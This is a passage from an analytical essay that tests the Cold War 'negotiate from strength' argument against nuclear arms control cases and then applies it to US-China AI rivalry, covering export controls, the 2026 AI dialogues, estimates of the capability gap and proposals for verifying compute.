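| Binary chemical weapons | Replace old shells; leverage | Already had a large stockpile | Yes | 5 (1985–90) | For sale; believed from 1985; partly checkable |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, because research usually began years before Congress or the president committed to a weapon. The last column is a judgement, and historians could dispute several entries.

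All three weapons that the United States traded away were responses to weapons Moscow already had. The United States was ahead in MIRVs and space-based defences, and it kept both. The cruise missile and the MX were also responses to Soviet weapons, but it did not trade them away.

The earlier bargaining example suggests why catching up might be worth more than pulling ahead. If B has already built its weapon, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If neither has built, building first helps A only until B matches it, which leaves both worse off than when they started.

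Counting treaties also overstates the support for the bargaining-chip argument, because in that example the two sides sign a treaty even when their weapons cancel out. Of the three traded weapons, only the Euromissiles were clearly hard to match. Cooper points out that they could hit the Soviet Union from nearby, while Moscow could reach the American homeland only with its long-range forces. The other two trades usefully ended a competition, but they are weaker evidence that building achieved more than mutual restraint would have. For missile defence, Johnson's failure to get talks in 1967 is some evidence that building did achieve more.

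The owner's willingness to give up a weapon seems to separate the weapons that were traded away from the rest, but this is partly circular, because the trade itself is one reason for thinking that the owner was willing. Evidence from before the deal is more useful. By 1970, American negotiators had reportedly offered to scrap missile defence. Reagan stated his terms for giving up the Euromissiles in 1981, and American delegates stated terms for the binary weapons in 1982. Stating terms was not enough, however, as in 1983 the administration offered terms for the MX that its own officials did not expect Moscow to accept.

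### Why the order of events does not settle the cause

Seven cases are few, and they are not independent. The Euromissiles, the MX, SDI and the binary weapons were all discussed in talks with the same Soviet government in the 1980s. If Gorbachev changed Soviet policy for reasons of his own, that one change would look like four separate successes for American weapons. All seven cases also involve the same two rivals, so they are weak evidence of how a different pair would behave.

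The choice of examples adds a bias. Woolf observes that supporters of the argument usually begin with a successful negotiation and then look for spending that came before it. They will nearly always find some, because the United States was developing one nuclear weapon or another throughout the Cold War. Weapons development that continued every year cannot by itself explain why a treaty came in 1972 and not in 1982. This method also leaves out failures. Cooper's main examples are the ABM, INF and START treaties, and he counts MIRVs as pressure that helped to produce the ABM Treaty, not as a weapon that the two governments failed to limit.

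Around 1985, American missiles were arriving in Europe, SDI was getting under way, Reagan was starting his second term and Gorbachev was taking power. Howard De Wolf correctly noted that arms control had made more progress since SDI began. But it had also made more progress since Gorbachev took power, so the timing alone doesn't show that SDI was responsible.

The prospect of a treaty may also cause a build-up, if a government arms partly to win support for the treaty. Cameron's 2020 essay gives the example of the 1963 test ban. Defending the treaty, McNamara told the Senate that it could increase American nuclear superiority, and he privately assured the West German chancellor that the West's growing military power had made the treaty possible. In such a case, a treaty and a build-up occur together even if the build-up did nothing to persuade Moscow.

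That essay also gives reasons for the treaties of 1963 to 1972 that have little to do with any particular weapon. Both superpowers feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer countries, and allies who were growing restless. If Moscow joined the talks on missile defence because of these shared worries, Safeguard deserves less of the credit.

### Two ways of reading the same treaties

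Woolf examines each of the four treaties that supporters cite most often. She asks how firmly Washington backed the weapon, whether the talks progressed when spending rose, and what else had changed. This method can show that a build-up was not the only cause of an agreement and may not have been needed, but it cannot rule out that the build-up had some effect. Woolf does not claim that it can, and she allows that Reagan's build-up may have contributed to START.

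She also questions whether American strength led to Soviet concessions. A weaker state can improve its position by building weapons, and the Soviet Union often did so while it negotiated. In 2020 Billingslea, the American envoy, said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Woolf replies that even with a large economy, voters might not pay for an arms race, and the military might not spend the extra money on nuclear weapons.

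Cooper accepts that leaders, budgets and technology matter, but thinks they usually matter less than hard power. He objects that spending is the wrong measure, because the missiles in Europe and the fear of SDI may have affected Moscow in ways that budgets do not show. He also suggests that the burden of the arms race may have helped Gorbachev to power. That is possible, but it turns the main rival explanation into support for his own, which makes his view hard to refute. He acknowledges that some recent scholars doubt that the arms race pushed the Soviet economy into collapse.

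His best evidence is a comparison between two periods. Moscow refused a freeze in 1967, when it was behind in offensive missiles. By the early 1980s, in his account, it was ahead, and it supported the nuclear freeze that American protesters were demanding. Reagan opposed the freeze because it would lock in a Soviet lead. This comparison is more persuasive than a case in which a treaty followed a new weapon, because the side that was behind opposed a freeze both times, first Moscow and then Washington.

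But the comparison is evidence against seeking agreement through superiority, because in both periods the side that was behind refused terms that would have kept it there. Cooper draws roughly this conclusion, since he wants the United States to close gaps but not to seek dominance. His evidence does not give the same support to people who cite the Cold War record in favour of racing ahead.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Woolf addresses people who want money for new weapons and say history proves that building them will bring results. Cooper addresses people who want to continue a policy of restraint that, in his view, has failed for over a decade. Each can fairly ask the other for better evidence than the Cold War provides. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that historians have few internal Soviet documents for judging whether a negotiation succeeded.

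They would also have to agree on what success means. Cooper describes START I as a rough balance. Cameron, in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that it left advanced American weapons relatively unrestricted while cutting the Soviet missiles that Washington feared most. If he is right, the build-up worked because the United States kept much of it. That would be a success for negotiating from strength, but not for anyone who had voted for a missile expecting it to be traded.

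### Studies that compare strategies

A better test would choose its cases in advance and include failures. Steve Weber comes closer in *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control*, which examines missile defence, MIRVs and antisatellite weapons. He starts from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Weber finds that many of the strategies governments used broadly fit this description, but only those close to what he calls "enhanced contingent restraint" promoted cooperation. As the name implies, a state's restraint depends on its rival's.

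This differs from the bargaining-chip argument because the rival's reason to cooperate is that the first state could start building, not that it has already built. However, the finding comes from three weapons and one pair of rivals, and a strategy can be hard to classify. On missile defence, for example, Johnson held back in early 1967 and then approved a system, and Nixon asked for more sites while offering to give up the whole programme. Supporters of either restraint or leverage could cite that record as evidence.

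In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson compare three ways of slowing an arms race: acting alone, bargaining tacitly and negotiating. They allow for governments that want different things, misrepresent what they want, have poor intelligence or misread what they see. This matters because a strategy that works on a frightened rival may fail on an ambitious one. They draw their examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war, which gives them more rivals to study than the superpowers alone. But this excludes the races that did end in war, where choosing the wrong strategy might have done the most harm.

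### Restraint without a trade

The argument also needs a comparison with cases in which a state held back without asking for anything in return. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), critics of American nuclear programmes have long claimed that other nuclear powers would show restraint if the United States did. But Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

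Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber in June 1977 fits Brown's remark. The Soviet Union cancelled nothing in return. It went on deploying SS-20s and MIRVed missiles, and its own large supersonic bomber, the Tu-160, first flew in December 1981. But the B-1 is a poor test of restraint as a strategy, because Carter did not make the decision part of a plan for reciprocal steps, and he chose cruise missiles instead, so the threat to Moscow did not shrink. The cancellation also did not end the talks, and the two governments signed SALT II two years later.

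The withdrawals of 1991 went much better. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He did not wait for a treaty but called on Moscow to do the same. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps and a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

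Both leaders had reasons to act quickly. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so short-range weapons in Europe had lost much of their purpose, and a failed coup in August had raised doubts about who would control the Soviet arsenal. A negotiated treaty would probably have come too late, because the Soviet Union broke up less than three months after Gorbachev's reply.

Moving quickly meant that neither side could check what the other did. Cooper cites estimates that Russia now has almost 2,000 shorter-range weapons and the United States has 200, but stresses that the Russian figure is very uncertain because no treaty has ever required inspections of these weapons.

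He also mentions a less famous example that fits his opponents' case well, though he does not point this out. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both cut American nuclear forces unilaterally, and in 2002 Bush and Russia wrote mutual cuts into the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. Scoville had recommended this order in 1977, with restraint first and a treaty afterwards.

The years of American restraint since about 2010 count against that order. The United States deployed no new intermediate-range nuclear missiles even after it left the INF Treaty in 2019, although Russia had deployed prohibited ones. China's stockpile meanwhile grew by 40 per cent in five years, to more than 500 weapons. But the United States did not restrain its missile defence, which Russia had complained about since the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Cooper concedes that the withdrawal probably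 contributed to the Russian build-up, but considers this irrelevant because Russian leaders now value their advantage whatever its origin. The origin matters more than he allows, because if missile defence helped to start the build-up, an offer to limit it might do more to bring Russia back to negotiations than a few new missiles would.

### A limited build-up and the end of New START

Cooper wants Washington to build enough to convince Russia and China that neither can win an arms race, and to publish its treaty proposals at the same time. The treaty would limit all three countries to the same number of deployed or quickly deployable nuclear weapons, at or below the current American level. During negotiations, the three would freeze work on the most destabilising new systems. One of these, which China has tested, is a missile that enters orbit and can drop out of it with little warning.

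| Proposed American step | Could the rivals match it cheaply? | What the proposed treaty would do |
|---|---|---|
| Load 25 to 50 more nuclear weapons on existing missiles | Russia could, from thousands in storage | Limit the total |
| Study a heavy ICBM and nuclear hypersonic vehicles | Russia is already deploying both | Ban them or set low limits |
| Continue the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile | Russia already has nuclear weapons at sea | Count its warheads in the total |
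| Put more conventional medium-range missiles in Asia and Europe | Not easily, without bases near the United States | Leave them alone |

Loading a few dozen weapons is cheap and believable, but it would hardly change what Russia could expect without a treaty. The U.S. missile studies have the weakness Hayes described in 1974, since Russia would be trading existing missiles for American ones that exist only on paper.

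The missiles in Asia and Europe would put the most pressure on the rivals, for the same reason the Pershing II did. But the proposed ban covers only nuclear-armed land-based missiles of this range, so Washington would not be offering to remove its conventional ones. The conventional missiles might show resolve or help in a war, but they are not bargaining chips under these terms.

Cooper's plan tries to address the mistrust that surrounded the MX missile. He admits that cynical hawks could use the promise of arms control to win votes for weapons and then never negotiate. He would therefore have hawks endorse specific treaty proposals before or during the build-up, so that Congress and the rivals can see what terms the hawks would accept.

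He also expects cost to favour Washington. Russia already spends almost 6 per cent of its national income on its military, against less than 3.5 per cent for the much richer United States. He may be right, but the National Academies recount that military supporters of an American missile defence argued in the 1960s that the Soviet Union could not afford the race that would follow. The Soviet Union kept racing for two more decades. The United States is also constrained, since replacing its ageing submarines, bombers and missiles will take until about 2040 without adding to the force.

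The New START treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The months before it expired show how hard these causes are to separate. A supporter of leverage could argue that Golden Dome and the new money for the nuclear cruise missile led Putin to offer, in September 2025, to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. But Russia had claimed to be observing the limits ever since it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so the offer may only have extended an existing policy. The offer would also have left each side relying on its own intelligence to check compliance, because Russia had stopped allowing inspections.

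### What a third country does to leverage

In 2023 a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington repeated that China would not join talks yet, because its nuclear strength was "far from being on par" with that of the United States and Russia. This is a reasonable bargaining position for a state that expects to be stronger later. If China's position without a treaty improves every year, a treaty signed in ten years should give it more than one signed today. To change that calculation, an American build-up has to worsen the position China expects to be in ten years from now, not just its position today.

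Cooper thinks an American buildup could lead China to negotiate. He estimates that China needs at least a decade to match the number of weapons the United States deploys today, and the United States has thousands more in reserve. If Beijing saw American deployments growing, it might prefer to reach equality by treaty.

But closing the gap with Russia widens the US lead over China. The estimates he cites give Russia 4,380 weapons, the United States 3,708 and China about 600. Adding 672 weapons to match Russia would increase the US lead over China from about 3,100 to about 3,800. Daryl Kimball, an arms control advocate, warns that China would be tempted to build faster if the two larger powers exceeded New START's limits. Cooper answers that China may already be building as fast as it can. Even so, China could keep building for longer and aim for a larger force.

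A third country can also make equal limits impossible. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. Suppose the United States took this to mean that it needs as many weapons as the two combined, while Russia insisted on as many as the United States. Both countries could get what they wanted only if China had no weapons. Cooper's proposal avoids this problem by accepting equal ceilings for all three, which would allow two cooperating rivals to have twice as many weapons between them as the United States.

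A state is also less willing to give up a weapon that protects it against a third country. In the bargaining example, A gets 4 and B gets 0 if the talks fail after A has built its weapon, and a treaty is worth 10 in total. Suppose the weapon is worth another 7 to A as protection against a third country, C, and A would lose that protection by signing. A now needs at least 11 from a treaty with B, more than the 10 it is worth, so no deal is possible unless C joins or the treaty leaves A some other defence. The INF Treaty faced a version of this problem once Washington and Moscow both began to see it as a handicap against China.

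Including a third country in arms talks might help if a state's two rivals also fear each other. Cooper thinks it very likely that Russia and China still target each other, and cites leaked Russian documents from as late as 2014 with plans to use tactical nuclear weapons against a Chinese invasion. A treaty among Russia, China and the United States could offer Moscow a limit on Chinese forces and Beijing a limit on Russian ones, and the United States would not have to build anything to make that offer.

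## The case for leading in AI in order to negotiate

American officials now apply the doctrine of negotiating from strength to artificial intelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in Beijing on 14 May 2026 for President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, told CNBC (2026) that the United States could have "fulsome discussions" with China about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted the talks would be the same if China were that far ahead. He expected the two governments to agree on a protocol for keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors, after which Washington would spread American practices and values to the rest of the world.

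Bessent did not offer to give anything up. He cited China's willingness to talk as evidence that the lead mattered, but the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue. He thinks Beijing hopes to use it to get the technology it needs to catch up. If he is right, the American lead does give China a reason to talk, but that reason is to get help in closing the gap.

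### Plans for using the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early version of the argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to be clearly first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Once China saw that it would lose, Washington would offer to share the peaceful benefits and leave China's government alone, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He also thought that only a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down if its systems proved dangerous.

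McGuire has a more detailed plan. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI. He thinks this is close enough for China to believe it can catch up, so it is unlikely to accept limits or keep to them. He would tighten American export controls on AI processors, the chips used to train and run AI systems, until the lead reached 18 or 24 months. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. While the lead grew, the two governments would talk only about safety.

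McGuire argues that once the American lead was wide and growing, Beijing would want even modest limits on American AI badly enough to negotiate for them. He says it would also comply, because it would expect superior American systems to catch it cheating. His argument depends heavily on this last claim, since he says that any agreement made now would be impossible to verify. The Cold War cases also give little reason to think that a state becomes more willing to accept limits as it falls further behind. Moscow turned down a freeze in 1964 and Reagan opposed one in the 1980s, both times because it would have locked in the other side's lead.

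Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, returned from a visit to Beijing convinced that American pressure was working. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he reports that his Chinese counterparts complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing and the blacklisting of companies, always in that order. They then asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk. Beall proposes a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its controls, and below which the two countries would cooperate on the risks of AI being used as a weapon or escaping human control. He wanted only two things from the May summit, a sentence acknowledging the shared risk and an official on each side with the authority to act on it.

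Beall says the Geneva talks produced nothing because there was no leverage, and adds, "There is now." But the United States was already restricting processor exports in 2024. Beijing objected to American restrictions at the Geneva meeting too, according to a Chinese state radio account relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. Such complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt, but they do not show what China would concede to have them lifted, and Beall does not propose to lift them. He also argues that a shared threat can hold an agreement together without trust. If so, the two governments have a reason to cooperate whichever of them is ahead.

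### What Washington could offer

People who want to negotiate from a lead in AI often don't say what the leader would trade. It could offer to limit its AI systems, sell processors or slow down, and these offers would affect China very differently.

| What is traded | What Washington would do | Effect on China | Where the idea stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Limit its own most capable models | Less exposed to American AI | McGuire would consider modest limits once the lead is wider |
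| AI processors | Let China buy more or better ones | More capable AI of its own | China objects to the controls; McGuire would keep them out of the talks |
| Pace of development | Slow down if China does | Safer, but still behind | The administration says it must stay ahead |

Only the first resembles a Cold War bargaining chip, because the United States would give up something that threatens its rival. The resemblance is loose, since Congress paid for the MX partly because the administration promised to use it as leverage, whereas American companies build AI models to sell them.

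Washington has leverage because it withholds processors that China wants and could offer to sell them. Scrapping the Pershing II made the Soviet Union safer without strengthening its forces, but selling processors to China would improve Chinese AI, which a safety agreement would presumably aim to limit. The United States also could not take the processors back if China broke the agreement.

Washington has changed the terms of chip sales to China for reasons other than bargaining over AI. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong 2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 processor to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. On the day of Bessent's interview, CNBC asked him about a report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, and he said this was news to him. Bessent was conducting the AI talks, so he would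 presumably have known about the sales if they had been part of a bargain over AI.

This leverage may not last. By November Bessent was saying that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own processors, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump similarly said that if the United States did not sell processors to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Babic and Wong see leverage in the world's dependence on American technology, which is a reason to keep selling. A supplier that cuts off a customer completely can bargain only by offering to resume sales, and McGuire would not make that offer.

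China also has leverage over supply. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026. China could therefore answer an American threat to restrict processors by threatening to restrict these minerals.

Slowing down would use up the lead most directly. A country eight months ahead could pause for up to eight months before a rival that kept going caught up. But after meeting Xi in November, Bessent said "We must stay ahead", and called continued work at the frontier by American laboratories the best defence against Chinese models (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). By contrast, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development,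 without making this conditional on China doing the same, in a post quoted by VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### The danger that racing spoils the deal

In the earlier table of payoffs, each country did better by building, whether or not its rival built. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, think AI is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The table becomes a stag hunt if a country that builds alone gets 4 instead of 6 because it loses the benefits of cooperation. Each country then does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (5 instead of 4), but to build if it expects its rival to build (4 instead of 3).

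The outcome then depends on what each side expects, and a country that races to gain leverage leads its rival to expect a race. Babic and Wong fear that mistrust will make each government overestimate the threat from the other, which could start an escalating spiral or lead to reckless use of AI in a conflict. They support their choice of game by pointing out that many people can use the same AI model at once, so one country's use does not stop another's. That is true of a model that drafts letters, but Washington's hawks are mostly worried about military advantage, which one side can gain only at the other's expense.

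*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the hawks' premise that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, but argues that this is a reason not to race. A government that saw itself losing would have reason to attack or sabotage the leader's programme, and developers in a hurry would have less time to make sure they could control what they built. Aschenbrenner argues that a wide lead is safer than a close race. It does give the leader more time, but it also makes the leader more threatening to the country behind.

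Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments give up safety regulation at home to get ahead of rivals who are doing the same, and that all of them end up less safe. American officials have treated safety and leadership in AI as competing goals. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to KJZZ, Trump had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead. In November 2026 he said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

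A lack of domestic rules can also delay an international agreement. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the US and Chinese governments could warn each other about AI incidents, each would need a system requiring its own large companies to report them (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If a government postpones that requirement to stay ahead in AI, it also delays the agreement that its lead was supposed to make possible.

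### The danger that Beijing would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject this argument. They think a lead in AI is worth having but that Washington should not trade it for an agreement. They argue that Beijing wants international limits on AI because it is behind, so slowing everyone else would help it, and because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

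They also doubt that anyone could verify limits on AI. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and nothing that an inspector could count would change. According to the article's footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this passage, and the two authors edited it. The point is serious, and Claude's role has no bearing on whether it is right. Warheads on a missile were hard to see, but they had no civilian use.

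Their history is more one-sided. They cite Soviet nuclear arms control as a precedent for cheating, and the Krasnoyarsk radar supports that claim. But the Soviet Union also destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, and American inspectors verified it.

McGuire distrusts Beijing, as do Dodge and Hochberg, but they disagree about what it wants. McGuire expects China to refuse meaningful limits because it is behind, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to seek limits for the same reason. Both views could be partly right if China wants talks and international institutions that slow the United States but does not want limits that it would have to obey itself. A bigger American lead would then make China more eager for talks but no more willing to accept binding limits.

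### What Beijing says

China's public position has changed little since 2024. It favours talks and international rules and objects to American controls. In Geneva it said it was ready to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as a bid to set the rules and speed the flow of technology to China. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

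Chinese strategists seem to see the Cold War as a warning against making concessions. McGuire reports that leading military writers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In Townhall, Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how many years it took the superpowers after the Cuban crisis to start managing their nuclear rivalry together. The counterpart answered that this had not turned out well for Moscow. The Soviet concessions that some Americans cite as proof that pressure works therefore also make some Chinese strategists wary of conceding anything.

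### What the talks have produced

The two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). They had already met in Geneva, so it was the first only under their trade mechanism. Bessent had prepared it with Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks. McGuire advised keeping AI safety separate from export controls, but this arrangement makes that harder because the same officials deal with both.

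After Xi's state visit later that month, the governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other (the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

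Triolo told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

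On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the processor controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced processors to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms had been using them through data centres. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Beijing said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

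The meeting went ahead anyway, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of it. This counts against the fear that pressure must end the talks, but it is weak evidence that pressure produces concessions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by The Straits Times, thought Beijing was responding to the controls by courting Trump, whom it saw as its best hope of preventing more.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" to mean super intelligence. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This went further than McGuire had thought likely, since he expected the 2024 understanding on keeping humans in charge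 of nuclear weapons to be the only one of its kind. However, the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of these announcements commits the United States to limit its most capable models, sell more processors or slow down. China has not publicly accepted a limit on its models either. Both countries have an interest in warning each other about accidents and in keeping weapons under human command, and they would have it even if China were ahead. Bessent came close to saying so in November, when he told CNBC that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", though in May he had credited the talks to the American lead.

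## Which steps of the argument hold for AI

Beijing has little reason to doubt that the United States will keep building more capable AI. American companies sell these systems and would go on developing them without a vote in Congress, so AI meets the first of the five conditions more easily than Safeguard or the MX did. But Beijing also has to believe that Washington would stop in return for a concession, because a government that will build regardless of what its rival does has, in Schelling's terms, no bargaining chip. Bessent's "We must stay ahead" suggests that Washington would not stop.

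### Does the lead worry Beijing into a deal?

The Chinese complaints about export controls that Beall heard show that American restrictions hurt. It is less clear whether the American lead itself would make Beijing accept limits. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think that depends on what Chinese leaders believe the lead is for. If American AI looked like a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, Brundage and Werner would expect Beijing to compete harder. It might cut corners on safety, merge its AI companies into a national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. They also think China could build an enormous data centre much faster than the United States could. In April 2025 they judged that Chinese leaders did not yet see AI as a threat to Party rule.

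If they are right, more harm does not always mean more leverage. In the bargaining example, B gave way because matching A's weapon cost more than it was worth. A government that fears for its survival may match a rival's weapon at almost any cost.

Chinese leaders may also think they have nearly caught up. In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily reported that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had shrunk to about 3 per cent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*). A newspaper report is weak evidence of what a government believes, but a country that expects to draw level has a reason to put off negotiating, as China does in the nuclear talks.

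### A gap of months, not years

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI disagree, partly because some are in months and others are in test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimate how many months Chinese systems are behind. Caixin Global (2026) reports a performance gap taken from Stanford University's AI Index. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives a figure that Bloomberg Intelligence based on LiveBench, a ranking of models by their answers to questions and puzzles. The most recent estimates are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

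| Reported by | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Caixin Global | Top Chinese and American models | Spring 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| The Straits Times | Top Chinese and American models on LiveBench | October 2026 | 3 per cent, down from 9 in May |
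| Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 6 to 7 months, perhaps rising to 9 |
| Epoch AI | Openly released and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The percentages understate the gap between Chinese and American models. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's fell short of 100 by about 14 per cent more. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On a broader index from the company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65.

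The gap also varies with the task. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it far behind on offensive cyber tasks (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). CAISI, the American tester, cautions that its estimate of Kimi's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on a single set of 41 tasks. For a government worried about military advantage, the cyber result still matters more than the coding one.

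The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs about five years after the United States did. Chinese companies typically match an American AI system in a little over six months. The comparison is not exact, because American companies keep improving their systems in the meantime. The United States can therefore stay ahead for years even though China soon matches each system.

This is a problem for negotiators, since SALT I took them two and a half years and START I took nine. If Washington offered to give up a particular AI model, China would probably match it long before the two governments signed anything, so the offer would have to cover models that nobody has built yet.

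Open release shortens the time further. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and no government can recall the copies. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. An American promise to withhold a system is worth little once a similar one is free to download.

Export controls may be widening the gap again. Tom's Hardware reports that new limits on renting processors in Asia have allegedly delayed the GLM models, and that American companies are making it harder for rivals to train on their models' output. But DeepSeek is moving to processors made by the Chinese company Huawei. Brundage and Werner concluded in 2025 that the controls had slowed China's progress toward very powerful AI but would not stop it.

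### What the owners could still give up

The American government does not own the AI systems it would be trading. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and may give national interests less weight. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in stock market debuts in October 2026. Investors who pay such prices are counting on future systems, which a treaty would limit. Congress could stop the MX missile by refusing to pay for it, but to stop a new AI model it would have to forbid companies to build something their customers want. Arms contractors also fought to keep their weapons programs, but most could hope for another contract.

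A treaty also cannot erase what the builders have learned. After the INF Treaty, neither superpower could have replaced its missiles without new production, which inspectors were watching for. A company can delete an AI model, but its researchers still know how they trained it.

Governments could still limit future training, processors or the uses of finished systems. A ban on training runs above a certain size comes closest to a genuine bargaining chip, because it would stop both countries from building a more dangerous system than either has now. Limits on processors would be easier to check, but the same hardware also runs civilian services. Promises about use are the easiest to make and to break, because a government that agreed to keep a model out of its weapons or cyber operations could quickly reverse that decision, and outsiders might not notice.

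### How growing computing power shortens a pause

According to Fujimoto and Benz, nuclear inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can yet show whether an AI system is dangerous, so many proposals focus on the processors, which inspectors can count.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a tamper-resistant security device to each advanced AI processor, which would report or restrict what the processor does. Inspectors would examine a random sample of new devices. If they checked one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Such checks would help against secret training, which needs many processors, but a spy trying to copy a finished model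 might need to compromise only one.

Even if inspection works at first, it may become too expensive as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding processors. One country starts six months behind and learns mostly from the leader. Because it has less to learn as it gets closer, it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

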